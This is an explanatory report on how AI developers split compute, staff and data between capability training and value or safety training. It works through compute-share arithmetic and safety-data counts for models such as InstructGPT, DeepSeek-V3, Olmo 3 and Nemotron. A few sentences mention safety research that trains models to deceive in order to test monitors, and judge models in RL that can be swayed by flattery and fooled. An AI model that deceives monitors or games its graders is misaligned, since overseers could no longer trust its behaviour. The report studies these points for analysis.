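# How AI developers split compute and effort between capability and value training

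## What is being divided between capability and values?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, want them to be good at tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and running software tools. They also want the models to tell the truth, refuse to help with weapons, and keep to the character and principles the company has written down. Both aims draw on the same computing power, staff time and data, and the companies have published little about how they divide these resources. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a figure for safety's share of its research computing. In November 2026, Lifland proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that every frontier company regularly report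 such a breakdown and let outside auditors check it.

Any figure for this split is a fraction: an amount of compute, staff or data divided by a total. Compute is the work that AI chips do, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. People differ on what to include in both the amount and the total, and knowing how developers make a model helps explain why.

### How developers make a model

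Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Developers feed the model a huge body of text and other data and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge of language, facts and code.

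Almost all of what a model learns in pretraining is skill. The text includes plenty of writing about honesty and harm, which later stages can build on, but the objective is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which does not favour a true answer over a false one that is equally likely as text. The lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from the RLHF Book, gives this as one reason why developers needed further training methods. Pretraining shapes conduct mainly through data filtering, which many developers use to remove harmful material and examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

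Everything after pretraining is called post-training, but the boundary between the two is not sharp. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in making an open model at the Allen Institute for AI. Between pretraining and post-training, the developers added a "midtraining" stage on a smaller, hand-picked mixture of code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, followed by training on long documents. They deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mixture to prepare the model for later stages. Another developer might have saved the same examples for post-training, which would make its post-training look larger.

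Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, some written by people and many now generated by other models. Some examples teach skill, such as a worked solution to a programming problem, and others teach conduct, such as an answer that declines to explain how to make a poison and gives a reason. One dataset can contain both kinds, and the training procedure treats them alike, so what the stage teaches depends entirely on the examples. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, lists chat, instruction following, code, mathematics, reasoning and records of tool use in its fine-tuning mixture. It gives no details of the individual datasets, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the mixture teaches skill and how much teaches conduct.

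In many recipes, the next stage is reinforcement learning (RL) from feedback. In RL, the model tries things and gets a reward when a grader scores the result well. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a rule for good answers, so developers collect comparisons. In the classic version, human raters rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much a person would like the answer. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In RL from AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters, often using a written list of principles to compare answers. This judging model is the weak point of the method. *What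 Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that it can be swayed by flattery and fooled.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses less compute than the classic method. It trains the main model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO also avoids generating fresh answers during training, which the classic method requires. Two developers could therefore teach the same preferences from the same comparisons but record quite different amounts of compute.

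The feedback stage most resembles teaching values, but it also teaches skill, which people often overlook. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style as the behaviour that developers steer with it. For example, a rater who prefers the clearer of two explanations of a tax rule is rewarding usefulness. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes a feedback stage partly because open-ended quality has no automatic checker, and partly because no earlier stage explicitly examines the final answer for "harmful or incoherent content". The same reward covers harm, which is a matter of conduct, and incoherence, which is mostly a matter of skill.

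RL on tasks with checkable answers is capability training almost by definition. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, and a program rewards the attempts that match the known answer or pass the tests. Such tests can check whether code works but not whether the model was candid. However, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the company's RL stage as teaching models to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to solve science problems and write code. A total for RL therefore includes both capability and value training.

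Some developers keep capability and value training apart. ZAYA1-8B's developers ran four RL stages in a row. The first three dealt almost entirely with checkable reasoning, and a final "behavioral" stage handled chat, style and instruction following. This is about as clean a separation as the published recipes offer, but the behavioral stage still covers a good deal that few people would call values, such as tone, format and doing what the user asked.

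The order and relative weight of the stages have also changed from year to year. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a single pipeline in 2022 and 2023, from fine-tuning through a reward model to RL. By 2025, large-scale RL on reasoning was the main stage. In 2026, several developers began training specialist models in separate domains, then training one general model to imitate the relevant specialist on each kind of task. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who train for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning. A stage that once made up most of post-training can become a small part of it because the other stages have grown, without anyone deciding to care less about conduct.

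### Value training, safety research and safeguards

Developers use value training to shape a model's behaviour, including its honesty, refusals, character and adherence to a written constitution or specification. This training changes the weights of the model that customers will use. However, companies and commentators often use "safety" to mean one of two other activities.

Safety research looks for ways to make models less likely to cause harm. A team might train a small model to deceive and then test whether a monitoring tool detects the deception, or try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. Most of this research uses models that customers never see, and most of it doesn't change the released model. Some of it later contributes a better method or dataset to value training.

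Safeguards are classifiers and monitors that run beside a model once it is in use. A classifier may read each request and block the ones that look like an attempt to build a weapon, and a monitor may flag suspicious accounts for a person to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second key update, treats refusal training, filtering at deployment and later monitoring as successive layers, each included because the others sometimes fail. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments names its Safeguards team, which tests the company's policies with outside experts, separately from the research teams that study future risks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample disclosure for AI companies that puts safeguard classifiers on a separate line, outside research and development.

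The resources a developer uses for one of these activities are a poor guide to what it uses for the others, because each depends on different things. Safeguards need more compute as requests increase, so a company whose traffic doubles may need twice the classifier compute while its value training stays unchanged. The compute for safety research depends on the experiments, and a few on large models can use more than a year of work on small ones. The resources for value training depend on the method and on how many examples or attempts the developer uses. One activity can also substitute for another. A company that trusts its classifiers might put less effort into training refusals, and would then report more resources for safeguards and less for value training, for what may be the same level of protection. Some work also serves both safety and capability, and Westover and Sheffield (2026),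 in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

### Four totals

The choice of total matters at least as much. Four are in common use, or at least in common confusion.

The broadest total that could be divided is all the compute a company uses, which covers research, training and inference (running finished models). It is not obvious what this total should include. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Google and Meta also run recommendation systems on their chips, that Google rents chips to outside customers, and that other companies' data centres serve some of OpenAI's models, so it is debatable whose compute that is. Dean and Larsen add a category for idle chips, which a company may or may not count.

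R&D compute is narrower, covering experiments and training but not serving customers. The training run of one model is narrower still. It covers pretraining through the end of post-training, but not the experiments and abandoned attempts that came before it. Post-training alone is the smallest of the four.

Value training's share of compute depends on the total it is measured against. Suppose a hypothetical company uses 100 units of compute in a year, 60 of them for R&D. Its main training run takes 12 units, including 4 for post-training, and 0.2 of those 4 go to value training. Value training is then 5% of post-training compute, about 1.7% of the main training run, about 0.3% of R&D compute, and 0.2% of the company's total.

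| Total (invented figures) | Units | Value training, 0.2 units, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 4 | 5% |
| Main training run | 12 | 1.7% |
| R&D compute | 60 | 0.33% |
| All company compute | 100 | 0.2% |

All four percentages describe the same work, yet the largest is 25 times the smallest. Suppose the invented company also uses 3 units of compute for safety research, which is 5% of its R&D compute. Value training is also 5% of post-training, but the safety research uses fifteen times as much compute. A spokesperson could accurately say "5% goes to safety" about either one.

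Value training's share can also change while its amount stays the same. If the company doubles post-training from 4 units to 8 by adding coding practice, value training drops from 5% of post-training to 2.5%. If the company wins many new customers and its total use grows from 100 units to 200, value training falls from 0.2% of the total to 0.1% but stays at 0.33% of R&D. A falling share could therefore reflect either neglect or growth elsewhere, and readers need the absolute amount to tell which.

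Even the 4 units of post-training depend on a convention about what counts as training. During RL the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is inference. Dean and Larsen classify those attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Under a system like that, a line labelled "training" could leave out a large part of the compute used for RL.

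### Compute, staff and data

The example so far has counted only compute. A company can also count the people who work on safety, or the portion of its training data that concerns values, but there is no fixed way to convert between the three measures. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending separates R&D compute, other compute and staffing, though Epoch could not isolate staffing for Anthropic.

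The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates pretraining as highly intensive in data and compute, and post-training as only moderately intensive in compute but highly intensive in labour. Value training happens mostly in post-training, so it will tend to look smaller when measured in chip-hours than in working hours. In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute does not directly measure the effort behind it.

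The measures can move in opposite directions too. A developer that replaces human raters with AI feedback reduces the labour in its value training but adds compute. If a company hires safety researchers faster than other staff but expands compute for capability work faster than compute for safety, safety's share of people will rise while its share of compute falls. A team might spend months writing a few thousand examples of how a model should handle a suicidal user, then train on them in hours. In RL, the model produces most of the text it learns from, so value training's share of data could vary greatly depending on whether the developer counts the prompts it supplied or the model's responses.

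## How much of a model's training compute goes to its values?

The companies behind the leading AI models do not publish how much compute they use to train them. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, charted those models over time and found no total that a company had reported itself. Without those totals, nobody outside the companies can state what share of compute goes to value training in a current frontier model. However, developers have published the compute used in each stage of training for some older models and some open ones. Value training happens mainly in post-training, so the post-training figure is a rough upper limit on the compute used for value training.

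### InstructGPT and DeepSeek-V3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the compute used for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. For the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL from human feedback took 60. Together, these two stages used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

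Much of that 1.8% went to making the model useful. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The gains in what most people would call values were smaller. InstructGPT was somewhat more truthful than GPT-3 but no less biased, and it produced less toxic text only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer.

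Some of the 60 units of compute went to preserving the model's skills. RL on human preferences made the model worse at several public language tests, which the developers called an alignment tax. To reduce the tax, they added training on ordinary pretraining text to the RL stage. That compute could be counted as capability training, because it preserved skills, or as value training, because only the value training made it necessary.

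OpenAI's researchers concluded that alignment cost little compared with pretraining, even counting data collection and experimental runs. They also found that RL from human feedback did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in its size, so a small share of compute can evidently change behaviour a great deal.

Post-training took about 0.2% of the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3, a prominent model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that pretraining took 2,664,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, preparing the model for longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip, post-training cost about $10,000 out of a total of $5.6 million.

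Those 5,000 hours cover only the official run and leave out earlier research and experiments. They also leave out some of the compute behind V3's reasoning, which it learned partly by distillation, meaning training one model on the output of another. The teacher was one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which DeepSeek had trained with RL on top of V3's base model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. V3's post-training hours don't include that RL. When a model is distilled from another, its post-training hours can therefore understate the compute used to develop its skills.

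### The growth of RL on checkable tasks

RL on checkable tasks can absorb almost any amount of compute. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a grader scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every answer succeeds or every answer fails, none is above or below average, and the model learns nothing from the scores. Hard problems therefore take many attempts, and each attempt may include pages of written reasoning or a long series of tool calls. If a program can grade the answers, a developer can add problems and attempts without hiring more human raters.

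A year after V3, DeepSeek was using far more compute for post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining, and attributes open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little compute at this stage. Ten percent of V3's pretraining would be 266,000 chip-hours, more than fifty times what V3's post-training used. The comparison is approximate because V3.2 was built from a later version of V3 and DeepSeek gave a ratio rather than hours.

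DeepSeek's description strongly suggests that this work was mainly meant to improve capability. The company used large-scale RL to train separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, then had them generate training data for the final model. The work also covered writing and general question-answering. For the agent tasks, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. The final RL stage combined reasoning, agent work and what DeepSeek calls human alignment, because training on them in sequence can make a model forget what it learned earlier. DeepSeek used rules to score the reasoning and agent tasks, and a grader model to score general tasks against a rubric written for each prompt. The 10% covers all of this, with no separate figure for alignment.

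xAI went further with Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company described running RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. It had also expanded its checkable training data from mostly mathematics and code to many more domains. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. At the launch, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more than any rival model, according to Research & Development World.

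None of these statements gives a number of operations. "Pretraining scale" could mean that RL used as many chips as pretraining or as much compute. In the second case, RL made up about half of the training compute, compared with less than 2% for InstructGPT. In its announcement, xAI linked the extra RL to reasoning and tool use and did not mention training in honesty or refusals.

Pretraining loss offers another view of the same change. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before RL begins, so lower is better. Two models with the same loss start later training from roughly the same point, so a large difference in their final ability must come mostly from that training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article about pacing AI development, lists almost identical losses for three OpenAI models, 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3.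 On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than o3's, yet it scored only 137. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. These figures show that developers were making models much more capable after pretraining, but they cannot be converted into compute, since a better RL method could produce the same gain with fewer operations.

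### Post-training shares and what fills them

The share has not risen everywhere. EngGPT2, a much smaller open model from March 2026, took about 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to pretrain and about 4,000 to post-train, or 1.7% of the pretraining figure. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training used 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, which was 0.6% of the 5.7 × 10²² used across all stages.

The two percentages differ because chips do less arithmetic per hour in post-training. The developers estimated that their chips ran at 21% of peak speed in pretraining but well below 10% in post-training. A model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Training also pauses for evaluations and for machines to synchronise. Post-training is therefore a larger share of chip-hours than of operations, so a developer can make it look larger or smaller by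 choosing which measure to quote.

| Model | Unit | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 64.9 | 1.8% of pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800-hours | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% of pretraining |
| Grok 4 (2025) | none given | none given | RL "at pretraining scale" | about 100% of pretraining, if the phrase refers to compute |
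| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | cost | none given | none given | over 10% of pretraining |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | A100-hours | 235,000 | 4,000 | 1.7% of pretraining |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | operations | 5.7 × 10²² for all stages | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.6% of all stages |

In 2022, the share of training compute spent on post-training was a crude proxy for the effort that went into a model's behaviour. It no longer is, because capability training has moved into post-training and now accounts for most of its growth. DeepSeek's post-training grew more than fiftyfold, from 5,000 hours for V3 to the 266,000 or more implied by V3.2's budget. Even if all of V3's post-training had gone to values and DeepSeek had then increased value training tenfold for V3.2, it would have taken 50,000 hours, less than a fifth of V3.2's post-training. If value training had stayed at 5,000 hours, its share would have been under 2%.

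So a rising post-training share doesn't show whether value training has increased or decreased. The tenfold increase in this example would be a large investment in values, but readers couldn't tell from the share alone whether there had been such an increase or a cut.

Newer recipes divide training by domain, but the split between capability and value training is no easier to see. DeepSeek again trained separate specialists for its next model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following as examples of their domains. The final model writes its own answers and learns to bring its predictions closer to the specialists'. The first three domains are capability training, and instruction following is only partly about conduct.

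Policy could lead companies to move even more capability training into post-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their development with shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objected that pretraining loss does not reflect what happens in RL. According to 机器之心's account of the argument, companies under such a limit would turn to smaller base models with much heavier RL, and might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. A company that moved next-token prediction this way would report a much larger post-training share, even though it was teaching its models the same things as before.

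### Estimating value training from an open recipe

When a developer publishes its training recipe, an outsider can estimate the compute for value training directly. The usual formula is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to run the token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

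Take a model with 32 billion parameters, pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. Its pretraining takes

6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose the developer then fine-tunes it on 100,000 examples of good conduct, each 1,000 tokens long, and goes through the whole set twice. That makes 200 million tokens, and

6 × 32 billion × 200 million ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The conduct training uses about 0.003% as much compute as pretraining. This share is the ratio of the two token counts, and it doesn't depend on model size because the number of parameters cancels out. To reach 1% by this method, the developer would need 30 million such examples.

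The formula also allows a comparison between InstructGPT and DeepSeek-V3. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. If V3's chips had worked as fast in post-training as in pretraining, its 5,000 hours of post-training would come to about 6 × 10²¹ operations, close to InstructGPT's 5.6 × 10²¹. The post-training share therefore fell from 1.8% to 0.2% almost entirely because pretraining grew, while the amount of post-training compute hardly changed. If V3's chips slowed down in post-training as EngGPT2's did, its true post-training figure is lower.

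### What the estimate leaves out

The 0.003% covers only fine-tuning on finished examples. RL adds the compute for generating answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations to generate each token, 6N to learn from it, and often another 2N to run it through a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy used to keep the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. The total per token is 8N without a reference model and 10N with one, so 6ND counts only 60% to 75% of the compute.

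Suppose the developer uses the same 100,000 conduct prompts for RL, with 16 answers to each and 1,000 tokens per answer. At 10N operations per token, the stage takes about 5.1 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.04% of pretraining. That is 13 times the fine-tuning estimate, mostly because the model now writes 16 answers to each prompt.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the tokens a model generates separately from the tokens it learns from, since a developer may throw many of the model's attempts away. If only one answer in ten passes a filter, then for a model with N parameters, generation takes 20N operations for each token the developer keeps, more than three times the 6N needed to learn from it.

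Grader models can use more compute than the rest of the RL stage. A grader the same size as the main model needs about 2N operations to read each token of an answer. One that is ten times larger needs 20N, twice as much as everything else in the stage. This raises the total in the example to 30N per token, or 0.13% of pretraining, which is forty times the original estimate. The total would rise further if the grader wrote out its reasoning before giving a score or reread a long constitution each time. Grading adds more compute to value training than to mathematics training, where a simple program can do it.

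InstructGPT provides a rough test of these corrections. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated InstructGPT's fine-tuning at about 0.1% of pretraining compute, which agrees well with OpenAI's figures. It put the next step, based on human comparisons, at about 0.2%, but OpenAI's figure for the RL stage works out at 1.6%, roughly eight times higher. The 0.2% estimate appears to rest on a simple token count, since 256,000 RL episodes of 2,048 tokens each come to 0.17% of GPT-3's 300 billion pretraining tokens. Generating answers, running the other models involved and replaying pretraining text probably explain much of the gap, so a token count can be badly wrong for RL even though it works for fine-tuning.

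Finding a recipe that works also takes compute. Post-training took about nine days for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, and Ettinger and colleagues describe running each stage several times to find good settings. They explain that developers have to experiment because the theory of post-training, especially of RL, is less developed than that of pretraining. Testing intermediate versions also takes a larger share of the compute in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers to the test questions. If the developer in the example tried twenty full-size versions of its conduct stage, the 0.13% would become about 2.7%. The nineteen discarded versions count only if the total is all R&D compute rather than the training run alone.

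Estimates of total training compute also vary in what they cover. *Limite 1B* (2026) compares a small model with its competitors, using 6ND to estimate the training compute of each. The estimate for Limite includes pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning but excludes RL. The estimate for MiniCPM5 2B covers only a trillion tokens of midtraining, and the one for VibeThinker 3B covers only one stage of training on code. The developers disclose these differences, but dividing value-training compute by such totals would still give shares that measure different things.

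These corrections all raise the estimate. Another would lower it, because the calculation counts every token of a conduct example as values training. In some examples, such as a good answer to a medical question, most of the tokens may teach medicine and clear writing.

### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

In a rare disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he made this public because some laws apply their frontier-model rules starting at 10²⁶ operations, and he argued that a threshold based only on that number would miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish accepted that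 the disclosure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage.

The figure includes post-training. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish had confirmed this on social media. The figure is therefore more useful than one for pretraining alone, because it limits the total for pretraining, capability RL and value training. It also suggests that, even with the growth of RL, most Claude models have not passed a size that many observers had assumed they exceeded long ago.

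The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement. Nesov thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5, and sharply lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models. Errors of this size are common in outside estimates. Ritchie notes that Epoch AI's estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, and that researchers cannot produce an estimate at all for half of the models.

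Readers can't infer how Anthropic divides its training compute from a ceiling on the total. Suppose a Claude model used exactly 10²⁶ operations. At the 0.003% share from the simple fine-tuning example, value training would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly half as many as InstructGPT's post-training. At InstructGPT's entire post-training share, 1.8%, it would take 1.8 × 10²⁴, more than five times what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Both amounts are consistent with the ceiling, though the larger is over 500 times the smaller.

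A figure for one run also leaves out much of the work behind it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies still need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL. McCandlish's ceiling includes the RL in a model's own run but not the earlier experiments, and it is unclear whether it includes the compute that other models used to write training data or grade answers. Anthropic also runs thousands of RL environments and post-trained four models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, in the same batch. The work of designing those environments served all four models, so it can't be measured from any single model's total.

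## How much of the training data is about values and safety?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish their training data mixes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the data concerns values or safety. Several developers of open models do publish theirs, often with the number of examples in each dataset. Their figures show how much safety data they used to train a working model, although a company with far more users may well use more.

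### Safety data in open models

Olmo 3 has one of the fullest published breakdowns. The Allen Institute for AI released a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Ettinger and colleagues list the datasets they used for fine-tuning and preference training, and put three of them in a safety category. Those three make up about 4% of the fine-tuning examples for Think and 5% for Instruct. They make up more of the preference data, at 6% for Think and 10% for Instruct.

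Nvidia's open Nemotron models use a much smaller share. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2,000 safety examples, compared with 2 million for science and 1.5 million for mathematics. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes fine-tuning on more than 7 million examples, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts Super's safety set at 45,000. For Ultra, a larger model with 550 billion parameters, Nvidia expanded the set to 135,000 by adding translations of the English examples, about 15,000 in each of six languages.

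| Model and stage | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, fine-tuning | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference data | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference data | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 2, fine-tuning | 2,000 | over 5.4 million | under 0.04% |
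| Nemotron 3 Super, fine-tuning | 45,000 | over 7 million | under 0.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, fine-tuning | 135,000 | over 9 million | under 1.5% |

The totals for Nano 2 and Ultra include only datasets with a stated size. Nvidia gives no size for several of Ultra's datasets, including chat and science, so the true share of examples is lower than 1.5%.

Ettinger and colleagues reused Olmo 3's safety prompts from *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe for post-training. The previous Olmo model also followed that recipe, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the size of its fine-tuning mix as 939,104 prompts. If that mix contained the same 110,000 or so safety prompts as Olmo 3 Instruct, they made up nearly 12% of it. The total more than doubled for Olmo 3 Instruct, which alone would lower the share to 5%.

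A small share can also mean that a behaviour takes few examples to learn. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia set the size of each dataset by estimating how much data the model needed to do its best on that task alone. *Tulu 3* reports that safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the other datasets, meaning that it had little effect on what the model learned from them. Developers who find that safety data is separate in this way have no technical reason to add more of it when they add mathematics data.

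### What the safety label covers

Much of the safety data teaches a model when to help. One of Olmo 3's three safety datasets, WildGuardMix, began as training material for a moderation classifier. *WildGuard* (2024) describes 86,759 training items with direct and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, and answers that either refuse or comply. Tülu 3's developers found that contrasting prompts, such as those in the CoCoNot dataset, helped keep the model from refusing safe requests.

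Safety data is also a narrower category than data about values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out that Olmo 3's safety data mostly concerns misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous capabilities, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model itself. They put the number of safety examples in the Instruct mix at 150,000, but the counts in Olmo's own table add up to 110,295.

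Developers may classify honesty training as something other than safety. Nvidia trained one version of Nemotron 3 Ultra to admit uncertainty when it might otherwise invent an answer, then used that version to teach the final model. It classifies this work as instruction following and factuality. The model's score on a test of whether it avoids making things up rose from 4.8 after fine-tuning to 78.7 at the end of training, the largest gain among the 11 tests compared. None of that gain depended on the 135,000 examples labelled as safety.

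Developers also shape values by deleting data. Nvidia found that some of the models it used to write training examples had produced nationalistic narratives, so it searched for phrases such as "our values" and removed the examples that contained them. Ettinger and colleagues removed written reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. These deletions affect what a model learns, but they don't show up in a count of training examples about values.

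What a model learns from preference data depends on how the paired answers differ, as well as on the topic of the prompt. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, intending the contrast to improve reasoning. The two answers to a safety prompt may therefore both be safe, so the 5.9% for Olmo 3 Think's preference data probably overstates how much of that stage was about safety. In its safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia instead preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one when the request was harmful, and a helpful answer to a needless refusal when it was harmless.

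### Counting by examples and by tokens

A refusal may take a few hundred tokens, while a worked solution to a hard problem can take tens of thousands. In one of the mixes for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 9.45 billion tokens of mathematics came from a pool of about 628,000 examples, an average of roughly 15,000 tokens each. Nvidia set that mix's proportions by token count because the examples varied so much in length.

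The fine-tuning mix for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model shows how much the two counts can differ. The comparison below uses the actual numbers of examples, but assumes that each example in mathematics, science and code is 10,000 tokens long and every other example is 1,000.

| Part of the mix | Examples | Share of examples | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and code | 1,626,189 | 71.7% | 16.26 billion | 96.2% |
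| Safety | 89,642 | 4.0% | 0.09 billion | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 552,637 | 24.4% | 0.55 billion | 3.3% |

By this estimate, safety is 4% of the examples but only about 0.5% of the tokens. If safety examples were twice as long, they would still make up about 1% of the tokens. The two percentages should be much closer for Olmo 3 Instruct, because its developers removed the written reasoning from its examples.

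Which count matters more depends on how the developer averages the model's errors during training. Nvidia used two rules in turn for Nemotron 3 Super. Under the first, it averaged the error over all the tokens of output in a batch, so the weight of a conversation c was

weight = (output tokens in c) ÷ (output tokens in the whole batch).

Under the second, it averaged the error within each conversation and then across conversations, so each one had the same weight:

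weight = 1 ÷ (number of conversations in the batch).

The first rule would give safety about 0.5% of the total weight in the Olmo mix above, and the second would give it 4%. Nvidia changed rules partway through because long outputs were dominating the training, and the model was getting worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer. Many refusals are also short, so a change made for other reasons can alter how strongly a model learns from its safety data.

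Repetition also complicates the count. Ettinger and colleagues kept up to 16 worked answers for each problem in Olmo 3 Think's largest mathematics dataset, so its 753,000 examples come from about 47,000 problems. Counting distinct prompts instead would raise safety's share. In training Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia made many passes over small datasets and only a few over large ones. Five passes over a safety set of 45,000 examples take up as much of training as one pass over 225,000 examples. The Nemotron shares in the first table don't account for these repeats.

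### Safety in reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning counts exclude RL prompts. Olmo 3 Think's RL stage used 104,869 prompts and Instruct's used 171,950. The prompt categories are mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and general chat, with none for safety.

A stage's share of safety data is evidently a poor guide to its effect on safety. When the developers extended this RL for the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The chat prompts may have contributed, since another model judged the quality of those answers, or better instruction following may have carried over to the safety tests. By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score fell from 92.1 after fine-tuning to 88.9 after preference training, the stage with the highest share of safety prompts in any Olmo 3 mix.

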